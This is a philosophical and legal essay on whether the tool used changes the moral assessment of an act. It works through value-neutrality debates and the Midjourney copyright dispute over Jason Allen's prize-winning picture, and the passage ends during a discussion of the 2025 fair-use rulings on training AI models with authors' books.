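# When the Tool Used Changes the Moral Assessment of an Act

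## The claim that a tool makes no moral difference

People who defend a new technology often compare it with an old one that nobody objects to. They say, for example, that an image generator is only another kind of camera, so its users should be judged as photographers are. Under this tool-neutrality argument, an act done with a new tool deserves the same moral assessment as the same act done with an old one, because only the tool differs. The argument is an ethical one, but it comes partly from an older dispute in the philosophy of technology about whether objects can be good or bad in themselves.

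Recent examples come from software, film and social media. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel and still has the final say on what goes into it, told developers in July 2026 that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", in a message that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. Eline Van der Velden, whose company made an AI-generated actress named Tilly Norwood, answered angry actors by calling AI "a new paintbrush" and likening it to animation and puppetry, the trade magazine Broadcast reported. When people on the social network X were using the chatbot Grok to turn strangers' photographs into sexual images, a designer known as DogeDesigner compared Grok to a pen, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026).

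Most of the reasoning in such remarks goes unspoken. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The act done with the old tool deserves a certain moral assessment (for example, it is permissible).
2. The act done with the new tool differs from it only in the tool.
3. A difference in the tool is not a morally relevant difference.
4. So the act done with the new tool deserves the same assessment.

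The conclusion follows from the premises, since nobody can reasonably judge two acts differently without pointing to a relevant difference between them. A critic therefore has to reject a premise. Critics seldom dispute premise 1, because the defender picks an old act that everyone accepts. Someone who is sure that the new act is wrong, and that only the tool has changed, might still conclude that people judged the old act too leniently. But most critics reject premise 2 or premise 3.

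Attacking premise 2 means arguing that more than the tool has changed. The kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes argued this in January 2026, when Linux developers were debating guidelines for contributions made with AI and other tools. PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop* reports that Stoakes complained that treating language models as "just another tool" in effect assumes the kernel is immune to slop, meaning careless machine-made work. Torvalds called the position silly and replied that people who submit slop will not label it as slop, so writing about it in the documentation would achieve nothing. His objection is to a rule, and it could be sound even if Stoakes was right that language models differ from other tools.

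One can reject premise 3 by granting that only the tool has changed and arguing that this is enough to make a moral difference. A cyclist who hides a motor in the frame climbs the same hill in the same time as a stronger rival, and the other riders still call it cheating. A defender of premise 3 might answer that the effort differs too, so the motor is not the only difference. The dispute therefore depends largely on what "the tool" includes. If it means only the object the person held, premise 3 is plausible, but a new technology rarely changes only that. If it also includes the speed, cost, secrecy and skill that come with the object, premise 2 is easy to grant but premise 3 looks false. The argument needs both premises to be true under the same meaning, but it can seem persuasive when a phrase like "just a tool" is used in both senses.

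### The value-neutrality thesis

People use the same slogans to express a separate claim, the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts (objects that people make for a purpose) have no moral value of their own and that only their uses can be good or bad. This differs from the tool-neutrality argument, which is about acts rather than objects. Boaz Miller's *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* illustrates the thesis with a knife, which one person may use to murder an innocent person and another to peel an orange for someone who is starving. Sybren Heyndels's *Technology and Neutrality* (2023) quotes Noam Chomsky making the same point about a hammer and the mathematician Hannah Fry making it about GPS, which was made for launching nuclear missiles and now helps to deliver pizzas.

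Many philosophers of technology reject the thesis, and few of its supporters have argued for it at any length. Joseph Pitt is an exception. The title of his 2014 paper includes a version of the American gun lobby's slogan, "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller and Heyndels give similar reconstructions of his argument. If artefacts contained values, he reasons, people could identify those values by examining the artefacts. Since nobody can, he concludes that artefacts contain no values, or contain them only in some trivial sense.

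Pitt's best-known illustration is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, New York. According to a famous story that historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses kept the bridges low so that buses, and the Black passengers who relied on them, could not reach the beaches. Pitt asks where in the blueprint anyone can see the racism. The blueprint gives the height of the bridge and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing in it marks one number as a value and the other as engineering. In the finished bridge, only bricks and pavement are visible, and Pitt asks what colour a value would be or how much it would weigh. Pitt adds that the same object means different things to different people. A university's football stadium may mean prestige to its president and a professional career to a player, so it is unclear whose values the stadium would contain.

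Miller attacks both of Pitt's premises. An object can embody a value that nobody detects, and values in objects often work because people overlook them. Bars that divide a city bench into separate seats stop homeless people from lying down, and many passers-by never notice. Miller also rejects the claim that detection is impossible. If a function is value-laden, Miller proposes, an object embodies that value when it has physical features that it needs to perform the function well and that nothing else would reasonably justify. Pitt's fallback is that technology carries values only in the trivial way that every human decision does. Miller replies that objects outlast decisions. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges went on obstructing buses long after public support for segregation had fallen away.

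Heyndels also rejects the thesis, but thinks Miller gives the wrong reasons. Miller imagines a blind admirer of archery who values excellence in it but cannot recognise an excellent archer. Heyndels replies that the admirer might well recognise one from the archer's talk or the steadiness of the draw, and that being hard to notice does not make a value impossible to identify. Miller also argues that a danger sign embodies safety in its shape and reflective surface as well as its words. Pitt could answer that the metal is neutral and that all the meaning comes from the people who read the sign.

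Pitt's answer depends on the assumption that an artefact is only a physical object, and Heyndels disputes that assumption. A full list of a hammer's mass, shape and position would leave out the fact that it is a hammer. To describe it as one, a person has to say what it is for, which involves functions and somebody's intentions. Its function is also why a hammer can be bad or broken, which no description of its mass and shape can express. Engineers find out what things are for by ordinary investigation. Some functions have a moral aim, so anyone who can discover the function can also discover the value. Sea dikes in the Netherlands, for example, exist to keep people safe from floods, and spikes on a bench exist to keep homeless people off it.

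Heyndels concedes that this reply may not defeat a determined physicalist, and asks such a person to explain functions in purely physical terms. It is still the stronger reply, because Heyndels accepts Pitt's demand for empirical evidence and meets it. But it refutes only the claim that artefacts *cannot* embody values, which is how Heyndels reads the thesis. One value-laden object is enough to refute that claim, and a kitchen knife may still be as neutral as Pitt believes.

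The thesis supports the tool-neutrality argument less than the argument's defenders might expect. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, retells a case from the philosophers Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn. A terrorist in a large city presses a button on a suitcase, intending to kill ten million people. If the suitcase holds an atomic bomb, they die; otherwise, nobody is hurt. Someone can deny that the bomb has any value of its own and still say that its presence changes what the terrorist has done.

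*On Guns and other Devices* recounts that the upper class in feudal Japan learned the art of killing with a sword from childhood, whereas an untrained commoner with a gun could kill a samurai. The essay suggests that fear of this was one reason the Tokugawa government brought guns under its control. It concludes that both weapons have values built into them, but a follower of Pitt could accept the whole story and say only that guns changed who could kill whom. Even if a tool does have values built into it, using it may not make an act worse. Someone who sits on the barred bench to wait for a bus does nothing worse than someone who sits on a plain one, even if Miller and Heyndels are right about the bench.

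### What is under assessment

In the suitcase case, it is hard to say whether pressing the button is "just as bad" without the bomb. The terrorist has the same aim either way and seems equally wicked. But only the real bomb kills ten million people, and Tollon notes that only then would it make sense to demand reparations. Before comparing tools, one has to decide what is being judged, and there are at least four possibilities. They can be seen in a more ordinary crime, in which two nephews each murder an uncle for an inheritance, one with a kitchen knife and the other with poison in the uncle's tea.

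Both acts are wrong, and the choice of weapon makes neither permissible. One may still be worse, for example if the poison takes three days to work.

How much blame each nephew deserves is a separate question, because it depends on his state of mind. The poisoner must have planned the killing. The other nephew may have planned it too, or he may have grabbed the knife during a quarrel, and people tend to blame a killing in anger somewhat less. Each nephew is a user, the person who does something with a tool. For good acts, the matching question is how much credit the user deserves. A potter and the owner of a mug factory may both produce a sound mug, but admirers will praise only the potter for skill.

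The tool can also affect how responsible the provider is, meaning the person or company that makes the tool available or runs it for the user. The shop that sold the kitchen knife did nothing unusual, but a chemist who supplied a lethal dose of something with no household use, and asked no questions, bears more responsibility.

The last question is what rule should govern the tool. A legislature can sensibly require a license to sell the poison but not to sell kitchen knives, without holding that poisoners are worse than stabbers. Its reasons might be that poisoning is hard to detect and that nearly everyone who buys a kitchen knife wants it for cooking.

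Philosophers distinguish whether an act is permissible from how much someone is to blame for it, for reasons unrelated to tools. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an argument by Warren Quinn about people who enter a home without permission. Police need less justification to enter than ordinary citizens do. But if neither has any justification, the police break-in is, if anything, worse. Quinn argues that blame depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right at stake. A fact about an act can therefore strongly affect whether someone may do it but hardly affect how much they are to blame if they do it wrongly.

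### The differences people appeal to

Critics who say that more than the tool has changed usually have one of a handful of differences in mind.

| Difference | Meaning | Example with older tools |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How far the user's own choices fix the details of what the tool produces | A pencil leaves every line to the artist; a kaleidoscope leaves very little to the person who turns it |
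| Scale | How many acts of a kind people do, or how many people the acts reach | A rumour over the garden fence, and the same rumour in a newspaper |
| Fidelity | How closely a product resembles the real thing | A caricature and a waxwork |
| Ease of use | How little skill, time and money one act takes | A sword and a gun |
| Intent | What the user aims at in acting, as distinct from the purpose the designer had for the tool | A crowbar for opening a crate, or for opening a neighbour's window |
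| Delegation | Giving a task to another person or a machine that settles some of how to do it | Driving to the station, and telling a taxi driver to get there fast |
| Counterfactual impact | The difference between what happened and what would have happened without the act or the tool | Lending a street map to a burglar who grew up on the street |

Intent differs from the other factors because it belongs to the user, not the tool. It is relevant to these disputes because a tool's design may suggest what its buyers want it for. That suggestion is weak when the tool is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, as lock picks do. A locksmith and a burglar may have the same picks and skill and differ only in authorisation, which is permission from the person entitled to give it, such as the owner of a house or computer system.

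Fidelity matters most in arguments about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings that show real people doing or saying things they did not. Assessing a tool's counterfactual impact requires a baseline, a situation to compare its effect against. For example, a map greatly helps a burglar who would otherwise have had none, but doesn't help one who could have picked up the same map at the library. When the tool is an AI system, the resulting improvement in a person's ability to do a task is called uplift.

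### Varying one difference at a time

New tools seldom change just one of these things. The gun took less training than the sword and killed from further away. When people react differently to two acts, they cannot tell from the reaction alone which difference caused it. Moral philosophers usually address this by inventing a pair of cases that differ in only one respect.

James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, used a classic pair of cases to ask whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels explains that the cases must be otherwise exactly alike so that we can be confident this difference accounts for any change in the assessment. Most people struggle to see Jones's behaviour as any better than Smith's.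 Rachels concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that where a typical killing is worse, other factors make it so.

The same method works on tools. A difference between two cases may change whether the act is wrong, change only how wrong it is, be mere evidence of something else that matters, or have no moral effect. Authorisation often changes whether an act is wrong. If a locksmith opens the same door with the same picks twice, once at the owner's request and once against the owner's wishes, only the second is a break-in. A slower poison makes a murder crueller, and so worse, but murder is wrong with either poison. Poisoning in general seems to attract more blame because it is evidence of planning. If a diary shows that a killer who used a knife had also planned for a week, that difference in blame disappears. Whether the knife has a plain or carved handle makes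 no moral difference.

In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) discusses a much larger question than the choice of tool, and raises the possibility that a factor that seems to matter morally is merely evidence of something else that does. An equal distribution of well-being may be good in itself, or people may only think so because distribution typically affects total well-being.

Building a matched pair is harder than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scott Hill objects that Smith and Jones had different options, since Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, but Smith could not merely let him die. Hill imagines a third man who finds the boy drowning and chooses to kill him anyway, and judges that man worse than either Smith or Jones. Frances Kamm doubts that the two original cases are morally equal. If the boy could be brought back to life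 only if someone else died, Kamm thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for that purpose but not Jones. Comparisons of tools face the same difficulties. A new tool may give its user options that the old one did not, and two acts that seem equally bad may differ in what the wrongdoer owes afterwards.

Rachels's argument faces a deeper objection even when the cases match perfectly. He infers from one pair, in which the difference between killing and letting die seems not to matter, that it never matters in itself. Shelly Kagan (1988) argued in *The additive fallacy* that this inference assumes an act's moral status is a sum, to which each factor adds or subtracts a separate amount. If factors combine in some other way, a factor can make no difference in one pair of cases and be decisive in another. Someone might also describe an equally well-matched pair in which killing seems far worse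 than letting die. If being well matched were enough for a pair to settle the matter, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction.

Suppose the badness of distributing a picture is the harm each copy does multiplied by the number of copies. If the picture is harmless, one copy and a thousand copies both score 0, and someone who compared only these two cases would conclude that scale is irrelevant. If each copy does one unit of harm, the scores are 1 and 1,000. If badness were instead the sum of the two numbers, going from one copy to a thousand would add 999 whether or not the picture was harmful.

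The interaction can even reverse whether a factor makes things better or worse. Campbell Brown's *The Significance of Value Additivity* (2020) discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. If the value *v* of a person being both virtuous (G) and happy (H) were simply *v*(G) + *v*(H), a change from unhappiness to happiness would add the same amount, *v*(H) − *v*(not-H), whatever the person's character, and the Kantian view would be impossible.

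Brown offers a partial defence of addition. The simple rule counts overlapping facts twice, and it breaks down on its own terms: "H and H" says no more than H, so the rule gives *v*(H) = *v*(H) + *v*(H), which makes *v*(H) zero, and the same goes for everything else. Brown's corrected rule adds to the value of G only that part of the combined fact which does not overlap with G:

*v*(G and H) = *v*(G) + *v*(not-G or H)

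For a virtuous person, the change from unhappiness to happiness is now worth *v*(not-G or H) − *v*(not-G or not-H). For a vicious person, it is worth *v*(G or H) − *v*(G or not-H), which is a different quantity and may have the opposite sign. Addition is therefore compatible with the Kantian view, but Rachels's inference still fails, because the difference that happiness makes depends on the person's character.

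The test is therefore more reliable when it shows that a difference matters than when it shows no effect. If changing one difference alone changes the judgement, that difference matters in at least that setting. If the judgement stays the same, the difference has no effect on its own there, and someone has to test it alongside other factors before saying more. Premise 3 of the tool-neutrality argument, when "the tool" includes all that comes with it, is a claim about every setting, so one clear counterexample refutes it and no number of cases in which the tool made no difference can establish it. A defender who wants to excuse a particular act has an easier task, because they only need to show that the difference the critic points to has no effect in that case.

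## An image made with Midjourney and the comparison with a camera

In August 2022 Jason Allen won first prize in a digital art category for amateurs at the Colorado State Fair. His picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, shows figures in heavy gowns in front of a bright, round window. Allen had made most of it with Midjourney, a program that generates images from written descriptions called prompts. The prize was $300, but the win made national news and angered many artists. Allen has since argued in federal court that he is the author of the picture, just as a photographer is the author of a photograph.

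The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's main brief in the case, recounts how Allen said he made the picture. He entered prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four images each time. He picked one he liked, had the program generate variations on it, and accepted one of the results. He then enlarged that image, fixed its flaws in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with another program.

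American copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, but owners generally have to register it before they can sue for copying. Allen applied in September 2022, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The Copyright Office learned from press coverage that he had used Midjourney. It offered to register his own changes if he excluded the rest of the image from his claim. Allen wanted to register the whole picture and declined. The Office issued its final refusal in September 2023, and he sued a year later.

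The court had not ruled by early July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described the case as open. The law firm McBrayer had expected a decision in the second or third quarter of that year. Both sides had by then finished their written arguments, which are largely about how much control Allen had over the details of the picture.

### Sarony's choices and Allen's

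Allen's main precedent is *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case. Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde in New York, and the Burrow-Giles company sold copies without permission. The company argued that a photograph has no author, because a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it. The Court held that Sarony was the author because he had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

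According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen's lawyers stress that Sarony used a machine and human assistants and was still the author. They add that the law requires only a minimal spark of creativity, and that Allen showed more than that by choosing the picture's genre, tone, colours and style. In their view, the Office is policing how artists work instead of looking at what they make.

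This is a legal version of the tool-neutrality argument, and the U.S. Copyright Office accepts half of it in the government's reply. The Office agrees that someone can be an author while using a machine and without making the thing by hand, so it accepts that a mere difference in tools is irrelevant. But it denies that Allen's case differs from Sarony's only in the tool. Sarony won because of the choices he made, and the 1884 Court did not say that every photograph has an author.

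The brief's account of the two men's choices allows a rough comparison.

| Feature of the picture | Sarony | Allen, as he described his prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Chose the sitter | Described the overall subject and type of scene |
| Figures | Posed Wilde and drew out an expression | Did not claim to have set even the number of people |
| Clothing | Chose and arranged it | Did not claim to have set the type or colour of particular dresses |
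| Light | Arranged light and shade | Did not claim to have set where the light came from or how strong it was |
| Style and colour | Followed from the other choices | Described the style or era and how to use colour |

Allen's column may be incomplete because he never gave the Office his prompts. He said that revealing them could be like explaining a magic trick. The Office therefore couldn't compare his final prompt with the image it produced, and a very detailed prompt would have strengthened his case.

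Allen also cites a law review article's claim that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and work the camera. The Office answers that the 1884 Court did not consider this. That is a fair point about precedent, but it doesn't settle what credit Sarony deserved. If an assistant arranged the draperies without being told how, the assistant deserves the credit for them. The claim supports Allen's case only if Sarony directed his assistants as loosely as Allen directed Midjourney.

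### Why one prompt yields many images

Midjourney starts from random visual noise, like the static on an old television. A model trained on a large number of pictures removes the noise in small steps, and the prompt steers each step towards images that fit the words. Most prompts fit an enormous number of images. Which one appears depends on the starting noise and what the model learned in training, so the same prompt with different noise gives a different picture.

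In one example from the court record, someone typed "celadon owl pitcher" (celadon is a pale green glaze) and got twelve images. All showed a green ceramic pitcher shaped like an owl, but the shape, the shade of green and the colour of the eyes varied. The three words determined the subject and roughly the colour, and the program determined the rest. Sometimes the program does not follow the words. A request for a happy white bunny with low ears produced several bunnies with high ears, one of them with an ear missing, and at least one that looked unhappy. According to Midjourney's own instructions, a request for a party with "no cake" will probably produce a cake.

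One test of control is how much the result changes when the user's choices stay the same. A second photograph by Sarony with the same sitter, pose and light would have looked much like the first, whereas Allen would have got a different picture if he had entered the same prompt again. But repeatability is not enough to show control. Many image generators let people reuse the same starting noise, which gives nearly the same picture again, yet the user had no idea beforehand what that noise would become. Sarony could also predict how moving a curtain would change his photograph.

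The U.S. Copyright Office says that trying 624 times does not make up for this. It compares Allen to a collector who commissions a painting, gives general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector does not become the painter. The comparison fits as far as the details are concerned, but it is incomplete. A commissioned painting has a painter who deserves the credit, but with Midjourney perhaps nobody chose how the gowns fall, though the artists whose pictures went into the training data may have some claim.

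Repetition does add some control. Choosing one image out of four settles as much as answering two yes-or-no questions, since two questions allow four combinations of answers. Allen's 624 grids contained 2,496 images, so choosing one settled about as much as answering eleven yes-or-no questions (2¹¹ is 2,048), which is far fewer than the number of decisions in a crowded picture.

The sum changes if each choice shapes the next grid, because each round can then settle another two questions, and 624 rounds could in principle settle 1,248. The Office says in its brief that nothing in the record suggests the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, and that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image. But its own account of the facts includes the variations feature, which generates new images similar in style and composition to the one the user picked. Some of Allen's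 choices must have carried over this way, though the Office does not say how many rounds he used the feature for. He presumably also learned from his failures which words worked. The Office therefore probably understates his control. Even so, he would have gained most of that control by approving details the program proposed, whereas Sarony arranged the details himself.

Two older American cases in the brief show that control matters even when no AI is involved. In one, a man assembled a series of maps and told a printing firm in specific detail how to combine them. The court held that he could be the author of the result, although he didn't print it himself. In the other, a woman told programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author. The printers only had to carry out the man's decisions, while the programmers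 had to make many of their own. Maps and software also differ in other ways, but the courts gave the difference in control as their reason.

This leaves open whether a prompt could ever give enough control. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, concluded that prompts alone do not provide it "based on the functioning of current generally available technology", and that officials have to judge other human contributions case by case. The brief expressly sets aside newer models, released from early 2025, that can edit an existing picture on plain-English instructions. Someone who uses one to turn a single dress red, move a lamp and leave everything else alone is building up a picture one decision at a time, and so resembles Sarony more than Allen did in 2022. Mayer Brown (2026) noted in March that neither the Office nor the courts have said exactly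 how much human contribution is enough.

### Photographs that depend on luck

Photographers also leave a great deal to chance, and Allen's lawyers emphasize this. They quote a 1951 decision about engravers who copied old paintings. The judge remarked that bad eyesight, or a start at a clap of thunder, might cause a copyist to produce a variation, which the copyist could then adopt and copyright. The lawyers argue that if a thunderclap can contribute to a copyrighted work, random noise can too.

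The U.S. Copyright Office replies that the remark was an aside and concerned a slip of the engraver's own hand. It also says that randomness does not in itself rule out copyright. The randomness matters as evidence, because if the same prompt can produce twelve very different pictures, the prompt cannot have determined what any one of them looks like.

The second answer is better, and it works for photographs too. A street photographer may not know that a dog is about to leap across the frame, but still chooses where to stand, where to point the camera and when to press the button. The photographer deserves credit for those choices but not for the dog. American courts make a similar distinction. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), a case about a photograph of a girl riding on her father's shoulders, the court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the pose, the clothes or the church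 behind them.

Credit for a photograph depends on what the photographer controlled. For example, two people might set up identical cameras beside the same pond and get the same picture of a heron catching a fish. One waits in the cold and presses the button at the right instant, while the other sleeps and lets a motion sensor trigger the camera. Both deserve credit for the position and framing, but only the first deserves any for the timing.

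The objection from chance therefore helps Allen less than he hopes, because photographers also lose credit for what they leave to chance. But it does count against anyone who thinks that all photographs are superior to all prompted images. Someone who takes a phone picture without looking has decided less about it than Allen decided about his image. A reader who commented on IPWatchdog's article wondered whether, by the same comparison, most amateur photographs should lose their copyright. The law is unlikely to go that far, but if credit depends on control, a careless snapshot earns very little.

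### Editing, selecting and arranging

Artists who do more than prompt have a stronger claim. The U.S. Copyright Office told Allen that his changes in Photoshop had added "new creative authorship", and says it probably could have registered the picture if he had disclaimed what Midjourney generated. It refused because he claimed the entire image, not simply because he used AI. By its own count, it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

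Kristina Kashtanova wrote the story for the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and made the pictures in Midjourney, using hundreds or thousands of prompts. The U.S. Copyright Office decided that Kashtanova was the author of the text and of the selection and arrangement of the images and text, but not of the individual images.

Choosing and arranging many images counts as authorship, even though choosing one does not. Allen's own lawyers conceded that someone who picks up a shell on a beach may not own it as an author. But if the same person sets two hundred shells in plaster to make a portrait, the portrait is their work, even though they made none of the shells. Kashtanova chose the order of the pictures and the words that went with them, and nobody could have found that sequence in Midjourney's output. When Allen picked his favourite image, everything visible in it was already there. His later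 edits are comparable, on a small scale, to making the shell portrait.

### Copyright and credit

Another American case concerned a different question from Allen's, though it had seemed likely to answer his. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image and listed his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that a copyrighted work must have a human author in the first instance. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Thaler asked the Supreme Court whether an AI system's output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, according to *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a page by the Artificial Inventor Project, which is on Thaler's side.

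That left the appeals court's ruling in place, so a machine cannot be the author in a case like Thaler's. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) describes the point as apparently settled. But a refusal to hear a case is not a ruling that the lower court was right, and it does not bind the court in Colorado. It also leaves open whether a person who prompts, selects and edits can be the author, as Allen claims to be, because Thaler's case involved no such person.

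Even a final ruling for or against Allen would not settle how much moral credit he deserves. Copyright law determines who may stop others from copying a work, and legislators can design it with incentives and administrative convenience in mind. In 1988, Britain amended its law to protect computer-generated works that have no ordinary human author, and gave the rights to whoever made the necessary arrangements. An artist's legal rights can therefore differ between Britain and the United States even though the artist's skill is the same.

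Within American law, too, a work's copyright status doesn't determine whether its maker deserves credit. In 2011 a court denied copyright to a wildflower garden in Chicago because living plants owe their form to nature, but its designer could still deserve praise for it. A careless snapshot may have copyright even if it deserves no praise. American courts also do not grant copyright as a reward for hard work, whereas most people think that hard work adds at least something to the credit a person deserves.

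Romano Law reports that Allen says he spent more than 100 hours on the picture. Someone who types "space opera, Renaissance style" and keeps the first image uses the same tool, but Allen deserves more credit for persistence and for judging which images were worth developing. He also deserves credit for his idea and his edits. He does not deserve credit for skill at painting silk, because he did not use that skill. A photographer doesn't either, but nobody looking at a photograph thinks the photographer painted the silk.

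### Why people mark down AI-made work

Psychologists have found that people mostly react unfavourably to the use of AI. *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, by C. Blaine Horton Jr., Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023), reports six experiments with 2,965 people. Participants valued art less when it was labelled as made by an AI than when it was labelled as made by a human. They did so even when they said they could not tell the two kinds apart, and even when they believed that a human had collaborated with the AI. The visible quality of the pictures cannot explain this result. The finding about collaboration counts against Allen, whose case rests on how much he contributed.

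*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, by Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll (2025), reports four experiments on office work with 4,439 people. Participants who read about employees getting help from AI judged them lazier and less competent than employees who got other help or none. In a simulated hiring task, managers who did not use AI themselves were less likely to choose candidates who used it regularly, while managers who often used AI tended to prefer them. Perceived laziness explained much of the penalty, which shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job.

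Perhaps people also suspect AI users of passing off a machine's work as their own. In thirteen experiments reported in *The transparency dilemma*, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann (2025) found that participants trusted characters, including professors, analysts and artists, less when they disclosed their use of AI than when they said nothing. Deception cannot explain this loss of trust, because these characters had been open about using AI. But trust dropped further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it, which suggests that concealment also reduces trust.

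Effort seems to be the best-supported explanation of the three, at least for office work. Skill probably matters too, since participants rated AI users as less competent, but people may seem incompetent because they seem lazy. Deception increases the penalty but isn't necessary for it. None of these experiments compared an AI user with another worker known to have put in the same hours and shown the same skill, so they leave open whether people object to AI itself or treat it as evidence that the job was easy. If they treat it only as evidence, the penalty should disappear once they know the hours. The penalty shrank when AI suited the task, which is some reason to think that at least part of it comes from treating AI as evidence.

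AI users may not deserve the penalty that people impose on them. Managers' own habits changed which candidates they preferred, even though those habits had no effect on how diligent the candidates were.

### When the rules of a contest make the tool matter

It is usually fine to get a good result with less effort. Contests are different because many exist to test a particular ability. Taking a taxi across a city is ordinarily harmless, but taking one during a marathon defeats the point of the race. The rule against it makes the tool matter because the runners have agreed to compete on foot and each relies on the others to do the same.

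Allen broke no such rule in Colorado. The category was open to art that used digital technology in its creation or presentation, and he disclosed that he had used Midjourney. The two judges later said they hadn't known Midjourney was an AI program but would have given him the prize anyway. If so, they were rewarding the picture rather than the skill of drawing it. Another fair could reasonably decide to test drawing, and an entry like Allen's would be as out of place there as the taxi. Colorado chose a milder remedy, requiring entrants from 2023 to say whether they had used AI, which lets the judges decide how much it matters.

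The banned tool can even be a camera. In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real photograph of a seemingly headless flamingo in the AI category of a photography competition. It won a jury prize and a public prize, but the organisers disqualified it when Astray revealed that it was real. There was nothing wrong with taking the photograph, which presumably required more patience than writing a prompt, but letting it win would have been unfair to the entrants who had followed the rules.

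Hiding the tool is wrong in its own right. Suppose two people enter AI-generated pictures in a contest for hand-drawn work. One has misread the rules and says on the form how the picture was made. The other knows the rules and writes "pencil on paper". Both entries are ineligible, and the pictures may be equally good, but only the second person has lied to the judges and tried to take a prize from somebody else. It would also be wrong to tell the same lie outside a contest, for example to a buyer paying extra for a hand-drawn picture.

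Failing to mention a tool is harder to judge than lying about it. Artists don't have to disclose what brand of pencil they use, because knowing it wouldn't change what anyone thinks of the drawing. But an artist who doesn't mention AI misleads people who reasonably assume none was used and would care if it was. Allen told the fair he had used Midjourney, though the name meant little to the judges. He did not mention it in his copyright application, where using it affected what he could claim. In its brief, the government notes the omission but does not accuse him of intending to deceive.

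## Training AI on artists' work and the comparison with a student

Midjourney could generate images from Jason Allen's prompts only because its developers had trained it on many existing pictures. Many artists object that nobody asked their permission. The usual defence compares the model with a student. An art student studies other people's paintings, absorbs their styles and later sells pictures that compete with theirs, and nobody thinks the student owes those painters a fee. By the same reasoning, if a model also learns from existing works and then produces new ones, its developer should owe nothing either.

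The comparison with a student has the same form as the tool-neutrality argument, with a learner in place of a tool. Critics reply that the amount of output also changes, because a student produces a few works a year while a model can produce millions. The dispute is therefore largely about scale. In June 2025, two federal judges in northern California disagreed about the comparison in rulings issued within two days of each other. Both cases were about books, but the reasoning applies equally to pictures.

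Both depended on fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the copied work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, they ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning it gives the copied material a new purpose or character.

### Alsup and the schoolchildren

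In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic got their books. It first downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Later it spent many millions of dollars on printed books, often second-hand, which contractors cut up, scanned and threw away. Anthropic kept the files in a permanent library and trained its models on parts of it.

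The authors were the first to bring up human learning. They argued that training a model was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to forbid the model's training. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them again each time they remembered it or drew on it in their own writing would be unthinkable.

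In his discussion of the market, Alsup assumed the authors were right to predict that training would lead to an explosion of works competing with theirs. He answered that they might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well. In his view, copyright exists to encourage original works and doesn't protect authors from competition. He considered the scale of what Claude might produce, but held that competition of this kind doesn't count, however much of it there is.

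Alsup ruled that the training was fair use, and so was scanning the purchased books, because each digital copy replaced a paper one. Keeping a library of pirated books was not fair use, and that ruling led to one of the largest settlements in American copyright history, according to *Training on Trial* (2026). The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said that such a claim would make a different case.

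Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* welcomed the ruling on training as correct and equated training with the way people learn from past works. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, called the schoolchildren comparison absurd in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*, given the speed and scale of generative AI.

### Chhabria and the flooded market

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta, which had downloaded their books from pirate libraries and used them to train its Llama models. In his 2025 ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Alsup's comparison "inapt". He argued that teaching children to write is not remotely like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing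 works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

His alternative is market dilution. AI-generated books can take sales from human authors without copying any of their sentences, either because readers buy them instead or because they make the human authors' books harder to find. Chhabria thought established authors like Agatha Christie would probably keep their sales, but talented new writers might never get noticed. He thought news articles and gardening books were more vulnerable than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

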